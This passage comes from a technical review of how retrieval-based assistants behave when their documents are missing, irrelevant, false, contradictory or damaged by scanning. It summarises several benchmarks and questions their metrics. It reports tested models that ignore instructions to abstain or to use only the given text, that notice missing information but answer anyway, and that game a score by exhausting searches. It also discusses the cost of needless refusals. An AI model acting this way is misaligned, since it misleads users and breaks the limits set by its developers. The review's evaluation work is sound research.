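Chen and colleagues tested ChatGPT and five small open models, all now very old. The instructions told the models to reply to questions the documents could not answer with a set sentence, "I can not answer the question because of the insufficient information in documents." A program can easily look for that sentence, but it will miss a refusal worded differently. Despite the explicit instruction to refuse, the models frequently gave wrong answers.

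### Error rates with sufficient, insufficient and no context

Joren and colleagues chose 115 hard pairs of questions and contexts, often adding text that mentioned the right person or place without answering the question. People labelled the context as sufficient in 63 pairs and insufficient in 52. The table shows how five models responded to these pairs, in per cent.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
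|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

With insufficient context, every model abstained on at least half the questions, but the models still answered between 15 and 40 per cent of them wrongly. The models that did best with sufficient context did not give the fewest wrong answers without it. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 21 of the 52 questions wrongly, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 10 wrongly. With so few questions, any of these rates could easily be off by ten percentage points.

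Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human labels on 93 per cent of the 115 pairs, compared with 81 per cent for a simple check of whether the known answer appears in the text. Joren and colleagues then used Gemini to label the contexts in larger question sets. It labelled the context insufficient for 55.4 per cent of the questions in MuSiQue, even though that dataset supplies its own supporting passages.

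On these larger sets, the stronger models answered roughly 35 to 62 per cent of questions correctly despite insufficient context, far more than in the hand-labelled sample. The answer often came from their training. They could also guess yes-or-no questions correctly half the time, or use a passage that supplied one of several facts needed for the answer. Gemini's labelling errors also explain some cases. An assistant that abstained whenever its context was insufficient would therefore lose many correct answers, although a developer may accept that loss if every answer must be traceable to a document.

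Joren and colleagues also compared the models with and without retrieved text. Adding text reduced abstention from 84.1 to 52 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 100 to 18.6 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 34.4 to 31.2 for GPT-4o. Much of this drop is desirable, because the text lets a model answer questions it couldn't answer before. But the model also becomes more willing to answer when the text doesn't help. Rashtchian and Juan, who worked on the same study, report that Gemma answered 10.2 per cent of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1 per cent wrongly with insufficient context.

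That comparison overstates the effect if the questions with insufficient context were also harder, since the 10.2 per cent covers the whole question set. Retrieval does not always increase errors overall. When Mistral 7B, a small open model, received passages, its share of wrong answers fell from 63.6 to 59.4 per cent on MuSiQue and from 60.4 to 44.2 per cent on HotpotQA. A cleaner test would use only the questions with insufficient context and ask each with and without the passages.

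### Searching for answers that nobody has

When a question has no answer, search can still return text that looks like one. Xie and colleagues built OverSearchQA to test this, with 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about future events or unsolved problems, some rest on a false premise, and the rest leave out information needed to answer them. Each is paired with an answerable question of similar length and subject, so a model can't use those features to tell them apart. For example, "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?" is paired with "Where was the last world cup held?"

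Nine models each answered the questions without search and with up to ten searches of a 2025 copy of Wikipedia. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies, and its verdicts matched human labels 84 per cent of the time. With search, mean accuracy on answerable questions rose 13.3 percentage points, from 55.5 to 68.8 per cent, while correct abstention on unanswerable ones fell 7.0 points, from 54.7 to 47.7 per cent. Xie and colleagues report these as relative changes of 24.0 and 12.8 per cent.

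One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for most of the loss. Its abstention rate fell from 60.8 to 27.5 per cent. The table's last column gives the average of the other eight models' individual scores. Each cell shows the percentage without search, then with it.

| Why the question is unanswerable | Accuracy on answerable counterparts | Correct abstention, nine models | Correct abstention, without Hermes3-3B |
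|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 40.7 → 60.2 | 65.0 → 60.4 | 63.1 → 63.5 |
| False premise | 50.8 → 65.3 | 69.6 → 60.7 | 67.8 → 64.1 |
| Missing detail in the question | 73.8 → 80.6 | 27.7 → 22.0 | 27.1 → 23.2 |
| All | 55.5 → 68.8 | 54.7 → 47.7 | 52.7 → 50.2 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that search harms abstention, but the average harm for eight of the nine models was 2.5 points, and there was none on questions with no known answer. Low abstention rates are the larger problem. Even without search, these eight models tried to answer more than a third of the questions with no known answer.

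Allowing more searches made the trade-off worse for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. As the limit rose from 0 to 19 searches, its accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search and levelled off at about seven, while abstention on unanswerable questions kept falling. Xie and colleagues measure the cost as tokens per correct response:

TPC = Σ (g + 0.25x + 500s) / number of correct responses,

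where g is the number of tokens the model generated for a question, x the number it read and s the number of searches. A correct abstention counts as a correct response. The cost rose steadily with the search limit, because the later searches produced few new correct answers.

Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high barely changed how often it answered or abstained correctly, but almost tripled the tokens it used per correct response, from 517 to 1,492. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 74.1 to 74.6 per cent. Correct abstention fell from 46.6 to 45.4 per cent, a difference of about seven questions, which could easily be chance.

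Abstention also varied with the source of the documents, averaging 50.2 per cent across six models with the 2025 Wikipedia and 46.5 per cent with live web search. A noisy collection of web text without any Wikipedia pages gave 50.1 per cent, but cost 3.6 times as much as Wikipedia because the models kept searching. GPT-4o-mini abstained less often on a fixed unanswerable question after a series of answerable questions in the same conversation, while a series of unanswerable ones left its abstention rate about the same or slightly higher.

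### Documents that report the answer as unknown

Web pages and encyclopedias mostly record what people know, so a search rarely finds a statement that something is unknown. Xie and colleagues used a model to sort the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. The second group made up only 13 to 22 per cent of the retrieved content.

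The six models correctly abstained on 16 to 20 per cent of questions when all the sorted documents seemed to support an answer, and on 89 to 99 per cent when all of them indicated that there was no answer. Some of this difference may come from the questions, because a famous unsolved problem is likely to have pages that describe it as unsolved, and a model may also have learned this in training.

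Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents for each question to the collection, each indicating that the question had no answer. The average abstention rate rose only from 50.2 to 53.8 per cent. Xie and colleagues suggest that the retriever ranked the new documents too low, or that ordinary documents outnumbered them. A tester could separate these explanations by putting one such document directly into the prompt.

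### How tests label missing context

A tester can create insufficient context by removing the relevant documents, as Chen and colleagues did. When assistants search freely, each one retrieves different text for the same question, and the tester must label every result as sufficient or insufficient. Many tests avoid this work by using reference documents that their creators have already marked as relevant to each question. If the assistant retrieves none of these documents, the tester calls the context insufficient and expects the assistant to abstain.

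*Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. A user asks why glucose meters detect glucose but not other sugars, such as sucrose. The retriever misses the reference document but finds another one, which explains that the meters use glucose oxidase, an enzyme that is "very specific for only D-glucose". This passage answers the question, and the reference document contains it word for word.

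| Assistant's reply | Score under the shortcut | Score based on what the text contains |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains | Right | Wrong |
| Explains that the enzyme reacts only with glucose | Wrong | Right |

Kochergin and Konovalov tested the shortcut on 858 questions from RECOR, a set of 211 multi-turn conversations, with four retrievers of increasring strength. They measured strength by nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents rank nearer the top of the first ten. To produce the label, an open model, phi-4, read the top five documents along with a reference answer and judged whether they supported the core of that answer fully, partly or not at all.

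The shortcut's precision is the share of contexts it labels insufficient that really are insufficient, excluding partial cases. For the weakest retriever, phi-4 classified 375 of these contexts as insufficient and 173 as sufficient, so the precision was 375/548, or .68.

| Retriever | nDCG@10 | Questions with no reference document in the top five | Share of these whose context contained the answer | Precision of the shortcut |
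|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, current question only | .18 | 72% | 28% | .68 |
| BM25 with conversation history | .44 | 35% | 45% | .44 |
| Several BM25 searches with model-written queries | .55 | 23% | 68% | .18 |
| The same plus a dense retriever | .59 | 18% | 72% | .10 |

A stronger retriever misses the reference document less often, and when it does miss it, it has usually found the answer elsewhere. With the third retriever, 41 per cent of these other sources were documents that RECOR mistakenly labels as similar-looking but wrong, although they contain the answer. The rest were mainly near-copies of a reference document, other chunks of the same page, or reference documents for another question in the conversation.

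One objection is that phi-4 may have been too quick to label a context sufficient when it was on the right topic. Kochergin and Konovalov had Claude Opus 5.5 label 250 contexts without seeing the shortcut's labels, and precision again fell, from .70 to .21. They also had Qwen3-4B, a small model, answer from the disputed contexts. With the first three retrievers it answered 62 to 67 per cent of those questions correctly, compared with 23 to 30 per cent where phi-4 had found the context insufficient. Without documents it followed its instructions to abstain and answered only 1 per cent, so the answers came from the documents. The evidence for a steep fall in precision is strong, although the exact figures depend on the judge.

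The error can reverse a comparison between assistants. Take 100 contexts from the strongest retriever that lack a reference document, of which 72 contain the answer. An assistant that answers those 72 correctly and abstains on the other 28 has done very well. The shortcut gives it an abstention score of 28 per cent, and gives 100 per cent to an assistant that refuses to answer in all 100 cases.

The problem is less severe on MTRAG, a benchmark with human relevance labels and no deliberately misleading documents. Precision still fell there from .72 with the weakest retriever to .50 with the strongest, which means that with the strongest retriever, half of the clear-cut contexts the shortcut labeled insufficient contained the answer.

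Kochergin and Konovalov recommend that testers label each retrieved context by its content, using judges from more than one model family, and report refusals separately for sufficient and insufficient contexts. They also suggest checking each judge by showing it documents retrieved for a different conversation. Phi-4 wrongly found the answer in 4.1 per cent of these and Qwen3-14B in none. Four smaller judges did so in 7 to 31 per cent, which makes them too lenient for measuring absolute rates.

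### When the documents answer only part of a question

People often ask several things at once. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English test score is required and whether a 70 per cent average is enough. If the documents cover only the first two, the assistant should answer those and say that it can't answer the third. Joren and colleagues' binary definition classes the whole context as insufficient, so a single label can't distinguish this partial answer from a complete refusal.

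Mohammadi wrote five such three-part questions, on immigration, education and software, and paired each with six sets of reference text covering different parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered all 30 cases five times each. In one condition, the prompt supplied the reference text. In the other, Mohammadi added an instruction to answer only from that text and to say so if the text didn't cover part of the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged the replies.

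| Behaviour | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made a claim about a part the text didn't cover | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Answered a covered part but added an unsupported claim | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Left a covered part unanswered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

The first prompt did not forbid outside knowledge, and Mohammadi counts every claim drawn from outside knowledge as unsupported, even if it is true. The first row therefore shows how strongly behaviour depends on the instruction, but it doesn't measure how often users would be misled. The 0 per cent figure comes from only 40 distinct uncovered parts, so the true rate could be a few per cent.

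Most of the errors that remained under the instruction exaggerated the text, as when "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". A reader can't spot this without opening the source, and the first judge often missed it too. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same replies, the share of covered parts with an added claim rose from 2 to 17 per cent for Claude Haiku and from 8 to 19 per cent for Llama. Without the instruction, Claude Haiku handled more parts correctly than Llama according to the first judge, but the second judge found no clear difference.

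Mohammadi also tried RAGAS faithfulness, a common measure of the share of an answer's statements that the retrieved text supports. Sentences such as "I don't have that information" lowered the score because the text doesn't state them. All 20 replies in the check lost marks, including five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims. Relying on this measure alone would penalize an assistant for admitting that it lacks information.

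### Noticing the gap but answering anyway

A model that gives a wrong answer when information is missing may have overlooked the gap, or noticed it and answered anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguished these cases in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* by examining the reasoning that models write before they answer. Their questions were mainly mathematical, scientific and medical problems with a necessary fact removed, and the models could not retrieve documents. A judge model checked whether the reasoning mentioned that something was missing and whether the tested model declined to answer.

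The overall abstention rate is the share of incomplete questions on which the model detects the gap, multiplied by the share of those on which it then abstains. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B this was 0.453 × 0.411, or 18.6 per cent. The model missed the gap in 54.7 per cent of cases, and in another 26.7 per cent it noticed the gap but answered anyway.

| Model and method | Gap detected | Abstained | Detected but answered | Correct on complete questions |
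|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B | 45.3% | 18.6% | 26.7% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek 14B, prompted to check | 56.5% | 52.7% | 3.8% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek 14B, trained to judge first | 88.7% | 88.5% | 0.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 52.9% | 21.1% | 31.8% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3 30B, prompted to check | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, trained to judge first | 72.9% | 72.4% | 0.5% | 93.4% |

The prompt told the models to check that they had all the necessary information before solving the problem. The training taught them to write "answerable" or "unanswerable" before attempting a solution, and to stop if they wrote "unanswerable". Qwen3 detected no more gaps with training than with the prompt, and the improvement came from acting on the gaps it detected. Both methods lowered accuracy on complete questions by a few points.

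These results resemble Su and Cardie's finding that models can flag an ambiguous question when asked but rarely ask the user about it. The evidence from Gu and colleagues is more direct because the detection and the answer come from the same reply rather than from two prompts, but it still depends on what the judge counts as detection. A model may mention a missing detail in passing and then make a reasonable assumption, which is a smaller fault than recognizing that a problem has no solution and then inventing one.

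Nobody has yet shown that the same proportions hold for retrieval assistants. If the developer makes a search agent's reasoning available, a tester could run the same analysis on it, using contexts that a reliable judge has labelled insufficient.

### When an instruction to abstain helps

An instruction to abstain works best when the answer is clearly missing from the documents and the developer wants the assistant to use only those documents. Mohammadi's test met both conditions and showed the largest effect. OverSearchQA is less favourable because the retrieved text often appears to contain an answer. Xie and colleagues tested three changes to the prompt on six models.

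| Method | Accuracy on answerable questions | Correct abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Permission to abstain when a question is unanswerable | 69.9% | 60.2% |
| Examples of good abstentions | 69.6% | 63.4% |
| Check on whether the question is answerable, before answering | 69.9% | 61.5% |

All three helped, but the models still answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions. These results are averages, and the effects varied by model. Permission to abstain raised Llama 3.3 70B's abstention rate by 17 points but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions by 5.5 points. Qwen3-235B's abstention rate rose by 16 points with no loss of accuracy.

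Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many questions are unanswerable. The prompt with examples loses 1.8 points on answerable questions and gains 13.2 on unanswerable ones. If u is the share of unanswerable questions, and a correct abstention is worth as much as a correct answer, the prompt pays off when

13.2u > 1.8(1 − u),

that is, when u is above 12 per cent. Half the questions in OverSearchQA are unanswerable, which makes the prompt look better than it would in a service where nearly every question has an answer. If a false answer does more harm than a needless refusal, as it may in medicine, the threshold is lower.

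Mohammadi cites Setiawan's 2026 study of small models, in which an instruction to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading.

Training a model on examples of "I don't know" does not reliably teach it to abstain. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 MuSiQue questions after changing the answers to 400 of them to "I don't know". The model's abstention rate fell from 11.8 per cent to 1.2 per cent when the researchers chose the 400 at random, and to 2.2 per cent when they chose only questions with insufficient context. Fine-tuning without any such examples reduced the rate to zero, so the examples had some effect, but the other 1,600 questions had taught the model to answer. Gu and colleagues had more success with a method that rewarded abstention on incomplete questions and penalized it on complete ones.

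## What do irrelevant, false or conflicting documents do to the answer?

Irrelevant documents harm an answer mainly by taking the place of useful ones. False documents do more damage, because they can lead an assistant to give a wrong answer to a question it would have answered correctly without searching. Documents can be false without anyone tampering with them, because web pages go out of date, people mistype figures, and scanners misread paper.

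### Five faults and the response to each

The examples in the table use the question "What is the capital of the country of Georgia?"

| Fault | Example | Desired response |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance | A page on the siege of Sparta | Ignore the page and search again, or abstain if nothing better turns up |
| Factual error | A reference page with Kutaisi as the capital | Prefer better-supported documents, or attribute the claim if this is the only source |
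| Poor credibility | A clickbait site that correctly gives Tbilisi | Look for confirmation before relying on the site |
| Contradiction | One page with Tbilisi, another with Kutaisi | Tell the user about the conflict, and resolve it if the evidence allows |
| Scanning damage | A scanned page that reads "Tb1lisi" | Recover the word if the context settles it, otherwise say that the text is unclear |

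A source's credibility is separate from its accuracy, since a clickbait page can be accurate and a respected reference work can contain an error. If a test changes both at once, the results can't show which one affected the assistant's answer.

### A simulated search engine

*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaces the search engine with a simulator. Each time an agent searches, the open model Gemma 4 31B writes one document of about 100 words to fit the query, with a title and a web address. The tester sets separate probabilities that the document is relevant, true and credible. True documents draw on evidence supplied with the question set, while false ones contain severe errors. Documents of low credibility read like clickbait and carry an address from a list of misleading websites. Irrelevant documents address an unrelated question.

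Three people checked a sample of 50 documents. Their labels matched the intended ones 96.4 per cent of the time for credibility and 85.5 per cent for truth. Nearly all the disagreements about truth concerned documents meant to be true, which the checkers judged false in 13 of 69 cases. Some of the "sound" documents may therefore contain mistakes.

Rousseau and colleagues tested 12 systems. Six were OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The other six were five open search agents with 3 to 8 billion parameters and a second version of one of them, DR Tulu, with its reasoning suppressed. Under each of seven conditions, every system answered 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions usually take many searches to answer. This made 33,600 runs, and an agent could search up to 100 times in each.

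GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer was correct, wrong or an abstention. Two further outcomes cover runs that gave no answer because the agent used up its searches or stopped without marking a final answer in the required format. The table averages the 12 systems' published rates, in per cent. In each row after the first, only the named property varies.

| Documents | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Out of searches | No marked answer |
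|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sound | 65.8 | 19.3 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Half of low credibility | 64.7 | 19.2 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| All of low credibility | 56.8 | 18.7 | 5.9 | 11.0 | 7.7 |
| Half irrelevant | 58.3 | 23.1 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| All irrelevant | 17.7 | 36.8 | 16.8 | 15.5 | 13.2 |
| Half false | 47.5 | 31.0 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| All false | 17.1 | 49.4 | 15.4 | 9.6 | 8.6 |

Agents gave correct answers about as often when every document was irrelevant as when every document was false, but false documents led to many more wrong answers. An agent can tell that a page on ancient Sparta doesn't help, but a false page on the right subject looks like what the agent was searching for.

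The averages conceal large differences between systems.

| System | Wrong, all sound | Wrong, all irrelevant | Wrong, all false | Abstained or out of searches, all false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 15.0 | 24.8 | 26.0 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 3.8 | 5.2 | 8.2 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5 nano, medium effort | 13.8 | 23.8 | 44.0 | 32.3 |
| DR Tulu | 28.4 | 33.8 | 59.1 | 2.5 |
| SpiqaDR | 30.5 | 52.2 | 79.8 | 15.2 |
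| Search-R1 | 19.5 | 79.2 | 89.5 | 0.0 |

Search-R1 never abstained when the documents were all irrelevant or all false. Rousseau and colleagues attribute this kind of brittleness to training that rewards a narrow goal, such as a correct final answer. That is plausible, but the open agents are also probably much smaller than the GPT models, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from that of size.

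Noticing a fault did not guarantee a better answer. When all documents were irrelevant, SpiqaDR noted this in nearly 80 per cent of sampled reasoning steps on BrowseComp-Plus and nearly all on HotpotQA, but it still gave a wrong answer in about half of its runs. Gu and colleagues found a similar gap between detecting that a problem lacked facts and declining to answer it.

The credibility results are harder to interpret. Search-R1 was right in 80 per cent of runs with credible documents and 79 per cent with clickbait. GPT-5 mini at high effort fell from 63 to 33 per cent, mostly because it kept searching until it reached the limit. Every clickbait document in this condition was true, so an agent could ignore the warning signs without becoming less accurate. The condition therefore doesn't test the risk that Rousseau and colleagues see in agents that rely on obviously poor sources. Testing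 it would require low-credibility pages that are also more often false, but the study changed only one property at a time.

### Scoring abstention by the quality of the evidence

Accuracy alone treats an abstention as a failure even when the agent had nothing reliable to work with. Rousseau and colleagues therefore propose the Reliability-Aware Score. They first calculate the reliability of the evidence,

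ρ = T × R × F,

where T, R and F are the shares of returned documents that are credible, relevant and true. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong or unmarked one scores 0. An abstention, or a run that uses up its searches, scores 1 − ρ. If half the documents are relevant and all are true and credible, ρ is 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so abstaining earns 0.5, a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0.

An agent whose answer is right with probability p has an expected score of p if it answers and 1 − ρ if it abstains, so answering is better when p is greater than 1 − ρ. With the half-relevant documents, that means answering when it is more than 50 per cent sure. With perfect documents, ρ is 1 and abstaining earns nothing, so even a wild guess raises the expected score.

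GPT-5 nano at medium effort scored about the same with the worst documents (0.84) as with sound ones (0.83), although its accuracy fell from 83 to 41 per cent. Results for the worst documents are averages over the three conditions in which one property was entirely bad. Search-R1's score fell from 0.80 to 0.37 because it kept answering. GPT-5 mini at high effort had the highest score with the worst documents, 0.96, but it was right in only 27 per cent of runs and got most of its credit by running out of searches. At low effort the same model scored 0.90 with about one-eighteenth of the tokens and searches. Rousseau and colleagues acknowledge that a clear abstention may deserve more credit than running out of searches, and they report the two separately.

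Another weakness is that ρ describes the average document and doesn't account for what the agent has gathered. If half the documents are relevant, an agent that has searched five times has a 97 per cent chance of having seen at least one relevant document. Yet abstaining then earns the same 0.5 as abstaining after one unlucky search.

### Is a correct answer from memory a pass?

When every document was false, GPT-5 mini at medium effort still answered 60 per cent of the HotpotQA questions correctly. Without search it answered 65.5 per cent correctly, so the correct answers evidently came from what it had learned in training. On BrowseComp-Plus, the 12 systems averaged 0.3 per cent correct with false documents, because they could not answer those questions from memory. Guessing also helps on HotpotQA, where many questions ask the assistant to compare two named things. Without search, SpiqaDR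 got 57 per cent of the comparison questions right but only 11 per cent of the others.

As with missing documents, it is acceptable for a general-purpose assistant to give a correct answer from memory, but an assistant told to use only its documents breaks its instructions by doing so. Neither should rely on memory when the document is right and the model's knowledge is out of date, for example after an election. An assistant that ignored its documents altogether would score well on a test containing only false ones, so testers should include questions where the documents correct the model's outdated knowledge.

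Rousseau and colleagues recommend always running HotpotQA without search as a baseline, which also shows how often false documents override what the model knew. The search agent Search-R1 answered 32 per cent of HotpotQA questions correctly without search, but at most 21 per cent when search returned only false documents.

When half the documents are false, an agent can sometimes find the truth by comparing them. The true documents agree because they draw on the same evidence, while the false ones can each contain a different error. If five searches all concern the same fact, the chance that at least two return true documents is 81 per cent, and an agent could trust the version that recurs. GPT-5 nano at high effort lost 12 points of accuracy in this condition, and Search-R1 lost 29. But sites on the real web copy one another's mistakes, so agreement between pages is weaker evidence there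 than in the simulator.

### Four kinds of damage to a document collection

Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, tested stronger models on a simpler task. They turned 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, into short reference articles that name the right option. Claude 3 Haiku then wrote 12 damaged versions of each article, using four kinds of damage at three levels of severity:

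- Factual corruption replaces the right answer with a wrong one.
- A contradiction leaves the right answer in place but adds a statement that another option is correct.
- A numeric typo drops, adds or swaps digits in a figure but leaves the right option marked.
- Relevance poisoning adds two or three off-topic sentences and keeps the right answer.

All versions were in one index, and a filter restricted each search to one kind and severity, so the retriever stayed the same throughout. Five models each answered 700 questions under 15 conditions, giving 52,500 answers. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over severity.

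| Documents | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 86.7 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Undamaged | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Relevance poisoning | 99.3 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Numeric typo | 96.2 | 92.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Contradiction | 89.2 | 51.0 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Factual corruption | 74.7 | 52.2 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
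| All versions mixed | 95.0 | 82.4 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

All five models were less accurate when given documents with false claims than when given no documents. The severity of the false claim changed accuracy by at most four points. With contradictions, the moderate level did the most harm to four of the five models. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55.7 per cent when the contradicting statement was hedged, 41.1 per cent when it was moderate and 56.1 per cent when it was blunt. Claude 3 Haiku wrote the versions at each level and no person checked them, so the pattern may reflect how it wrote the moderate ones.

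The false-document condition is harsher than it may appear because the assistant usually had only one relevant source, which gave a wrong answer and attributed it to authoritative references. Each kind and severity of damage has only one article per question, so the other four retrieved articles were normally about something else. A model could resist only by trusting its memory, and Yang and colleagues note that the MMLU questions are probably in the models' training data. Opus 4.6's good result therefore doesn't show that it could spot an error in a company's private files. Knowledge doesn't fully explain the results, though, because Qwen3-32B knew more of the answers than Opus 4.6 but followed the false articles far more often.

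The program that produces the contradiction scores takes the first option letter in a reply, so an assistant that explained the conflict and declined to choose would get no credit, even though that may be the best response. Some contradictions can be resolved, such as two population figures that are each right for a different year, but two experts may simply disagree. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan and colleagues, 2025), which Rousseau and colleagues mention, sorts conflicts between sources into types and sets out the expected behaviour for each. A tester needs such a classification before labelling replies, because naming one answer can be right for one type of conflict and misleading for another.

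Off-topic text lowered the models' scores by at most five points here, but the search agents in DeepStress lost 48 points on average when every document was irrelevant. The results are compatible because the off-topic sentences in the first test came with an article that still contained the answer. Irrelevant text does much more harm when it replaces the evidence than when it appears alongside it.

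In the mixed condition, accuracy stayed between 75 and 95 per cent even though about 79 per cent of the retrieved articles were damaged. The condition is milder than it looks because, of the 13 versions of each article, only the three with factual corruption leave out the right answer. A score on a mixed collection is therefore weak evidence of what happens when the one relevant document is false.

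### How accuracy falls as noise increases

Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, varied the amount of irrelevant text in smaller steps. The test used 500 questions about Wikipedia passages, and each retrieved chunk had a 10, 20 or 30 per cent chance of being replaced with a random one. FLAN-T5-base, a small, old model, wrote the answers. F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer, and the figures are averages across four set-ups with different chunk sizes and numbers of chunks.

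| Chance of replacing a chunk | Right source among retrieved chunks | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71.1% | 0.548 |
| 20% | 63.9% | 0.485 |
| 30% | 56.1% | 0.442 |

Between the first and last rows, F1 fell by 19 per cent and the share of questions with the right source fell by 21 per cent. The similar size of the two drops suggests that most of the harm came from losing evidence rather than from distraction. A tester could measure distraction by adding random chunks while keeping the right one. The table has no noise-free row because Muthyam does not give a noise-free average for the same four set-ups.

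*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu and colleagues, 2024), cited by Yang and colleagues, reported that irrelevant documents even improved answers when placed in the right positions in the prompt. Each document's position is therefore worth recording in any noise test.

Retrieving more chunks makes it more likely that the right one is included, but it can also make the answers worse. In Muthyam's tests without noise, going from two chunks to five raised the share of questions with the right source from 72.6 to 83.4 per cent, while mean F1 fell from 0.510 to 0.426. F1 was highest, at 0.540, with three chunks. Muthyam suggests that the extra text diluted the model's attention. Truncation is another possible cause, because the model accepted only 512 tokens and the question came after the passages, so cutting off the end of a long prompt would remove it. Current models accept far longer prompts, so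 three chunks will not necessarily be best for them.

### Text damaged in scanning

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns images of pages into text that a retriever can index. Developers usually judge it by the share of characters it gets right, but that is a poor guide to whether an assistant can answer from the text. Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026), in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, give the example of a contract whose drafters had struck out "ninety (90)" days and replaced it with "sixty (60)". The OCR system read every character correctly but lost the line through the old figure. The assistant then received "ninety (90) sixty (60) days" and attributed the confusing wording to drafting errors in the contract.

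Sun and colleagues collected 570 documents of 11 difficult types, ran ten OCR systems on them, and put each system's output through the same retrieval and answering steps. The best system, PaddleOCR-VL, scored 78.2 per cent on these documents, compared with 92.9 per cent on a standard benchmark. The table gives averages across systems for some of the document types.

| Document type | OCR accuracy | Answer accuracy |
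|---|---|---|
| Several fonts | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Meaning carried by strikethrough, colour or bold | 82.9% | 52.8% |
| Watermark | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Historical books with unusual reading order | 42.8% | 50.2% |
| Table split across pages | 40.7% | 63.8% |
| Very long pages, such as receipts | 23.6% | 42.6% |

The two columns measure different things, so the size of the gap between them has no exact meaning, but the order of the rows is informative. A watermark garbles some characters, but the model can use the rest of the sentence to work out the meaning. When strikethrough is lost, the text is readable but has the wrong meaning, and the model has no sign of the error. With PaddleOCR-VL, the share of the needed evidence that the retriever found fell by about 11 points for documents with lost strikethrough, while answer accuracy fell by 41. For very long pages, both fell by about 20 points,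 which suggests that the evidence was lost before it reached the model.

In a further comparison, answers were 89.8 per cent accurate with a perfect transcript and 73.5 per cent with OCR text. Elsewhere the paper reports 100 per cent for the perfect transcript on every document type, so the absolute figures are less certain than the ranking. Giving GPT-5 images of the retrieved pages did not help on average, with accuracy at 52.9 per cent.

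Earlier benchmarks had similar results. *Lost in OCR Translation* (2025) describes one in which single-character errors significantly reduced the accuracy of answers. It also discusses the benchmark from *OCR Hinders RAG* (2024), which found that even leading OCR systems often fail to produce a good collection for retrieval. The question-writing instructions for that benchmark sensibly forbid vague references such as "the report", so that an unclear question isn't mistaken for a scanning fault.

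The numeric typos in Yang and colleagues' test, which partly simulate scanning errors, lowered scores by only 3 to 10 points. That probably understates the danger, because the article still marked the right option. If a user asks for a dose and the scan has turned 100 into 1000, the wrong number goes into the answer.

### What filtering can remove, and what it may discard

Because irrelevant text makes answers worse, many developers filter or rerank documents before the model reads them. Reranking helps only if it adds information that the first ranking lacked. Muthyam's reranker used much the same similarity measure as the retriever, and in the strongest configuration, the scores with and without reranking were identical to three decimal places.

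Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *ReFilter*, filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. A separate encoder turns the retrieved text into vectors, one per token, and a small trained component, the gate, gives each token a weight. In simplified form,

w_j = μ_j × σ(W · [c_j ; h] + a)

h′ = h + α × LayerNorm(Σ w_j c_j),

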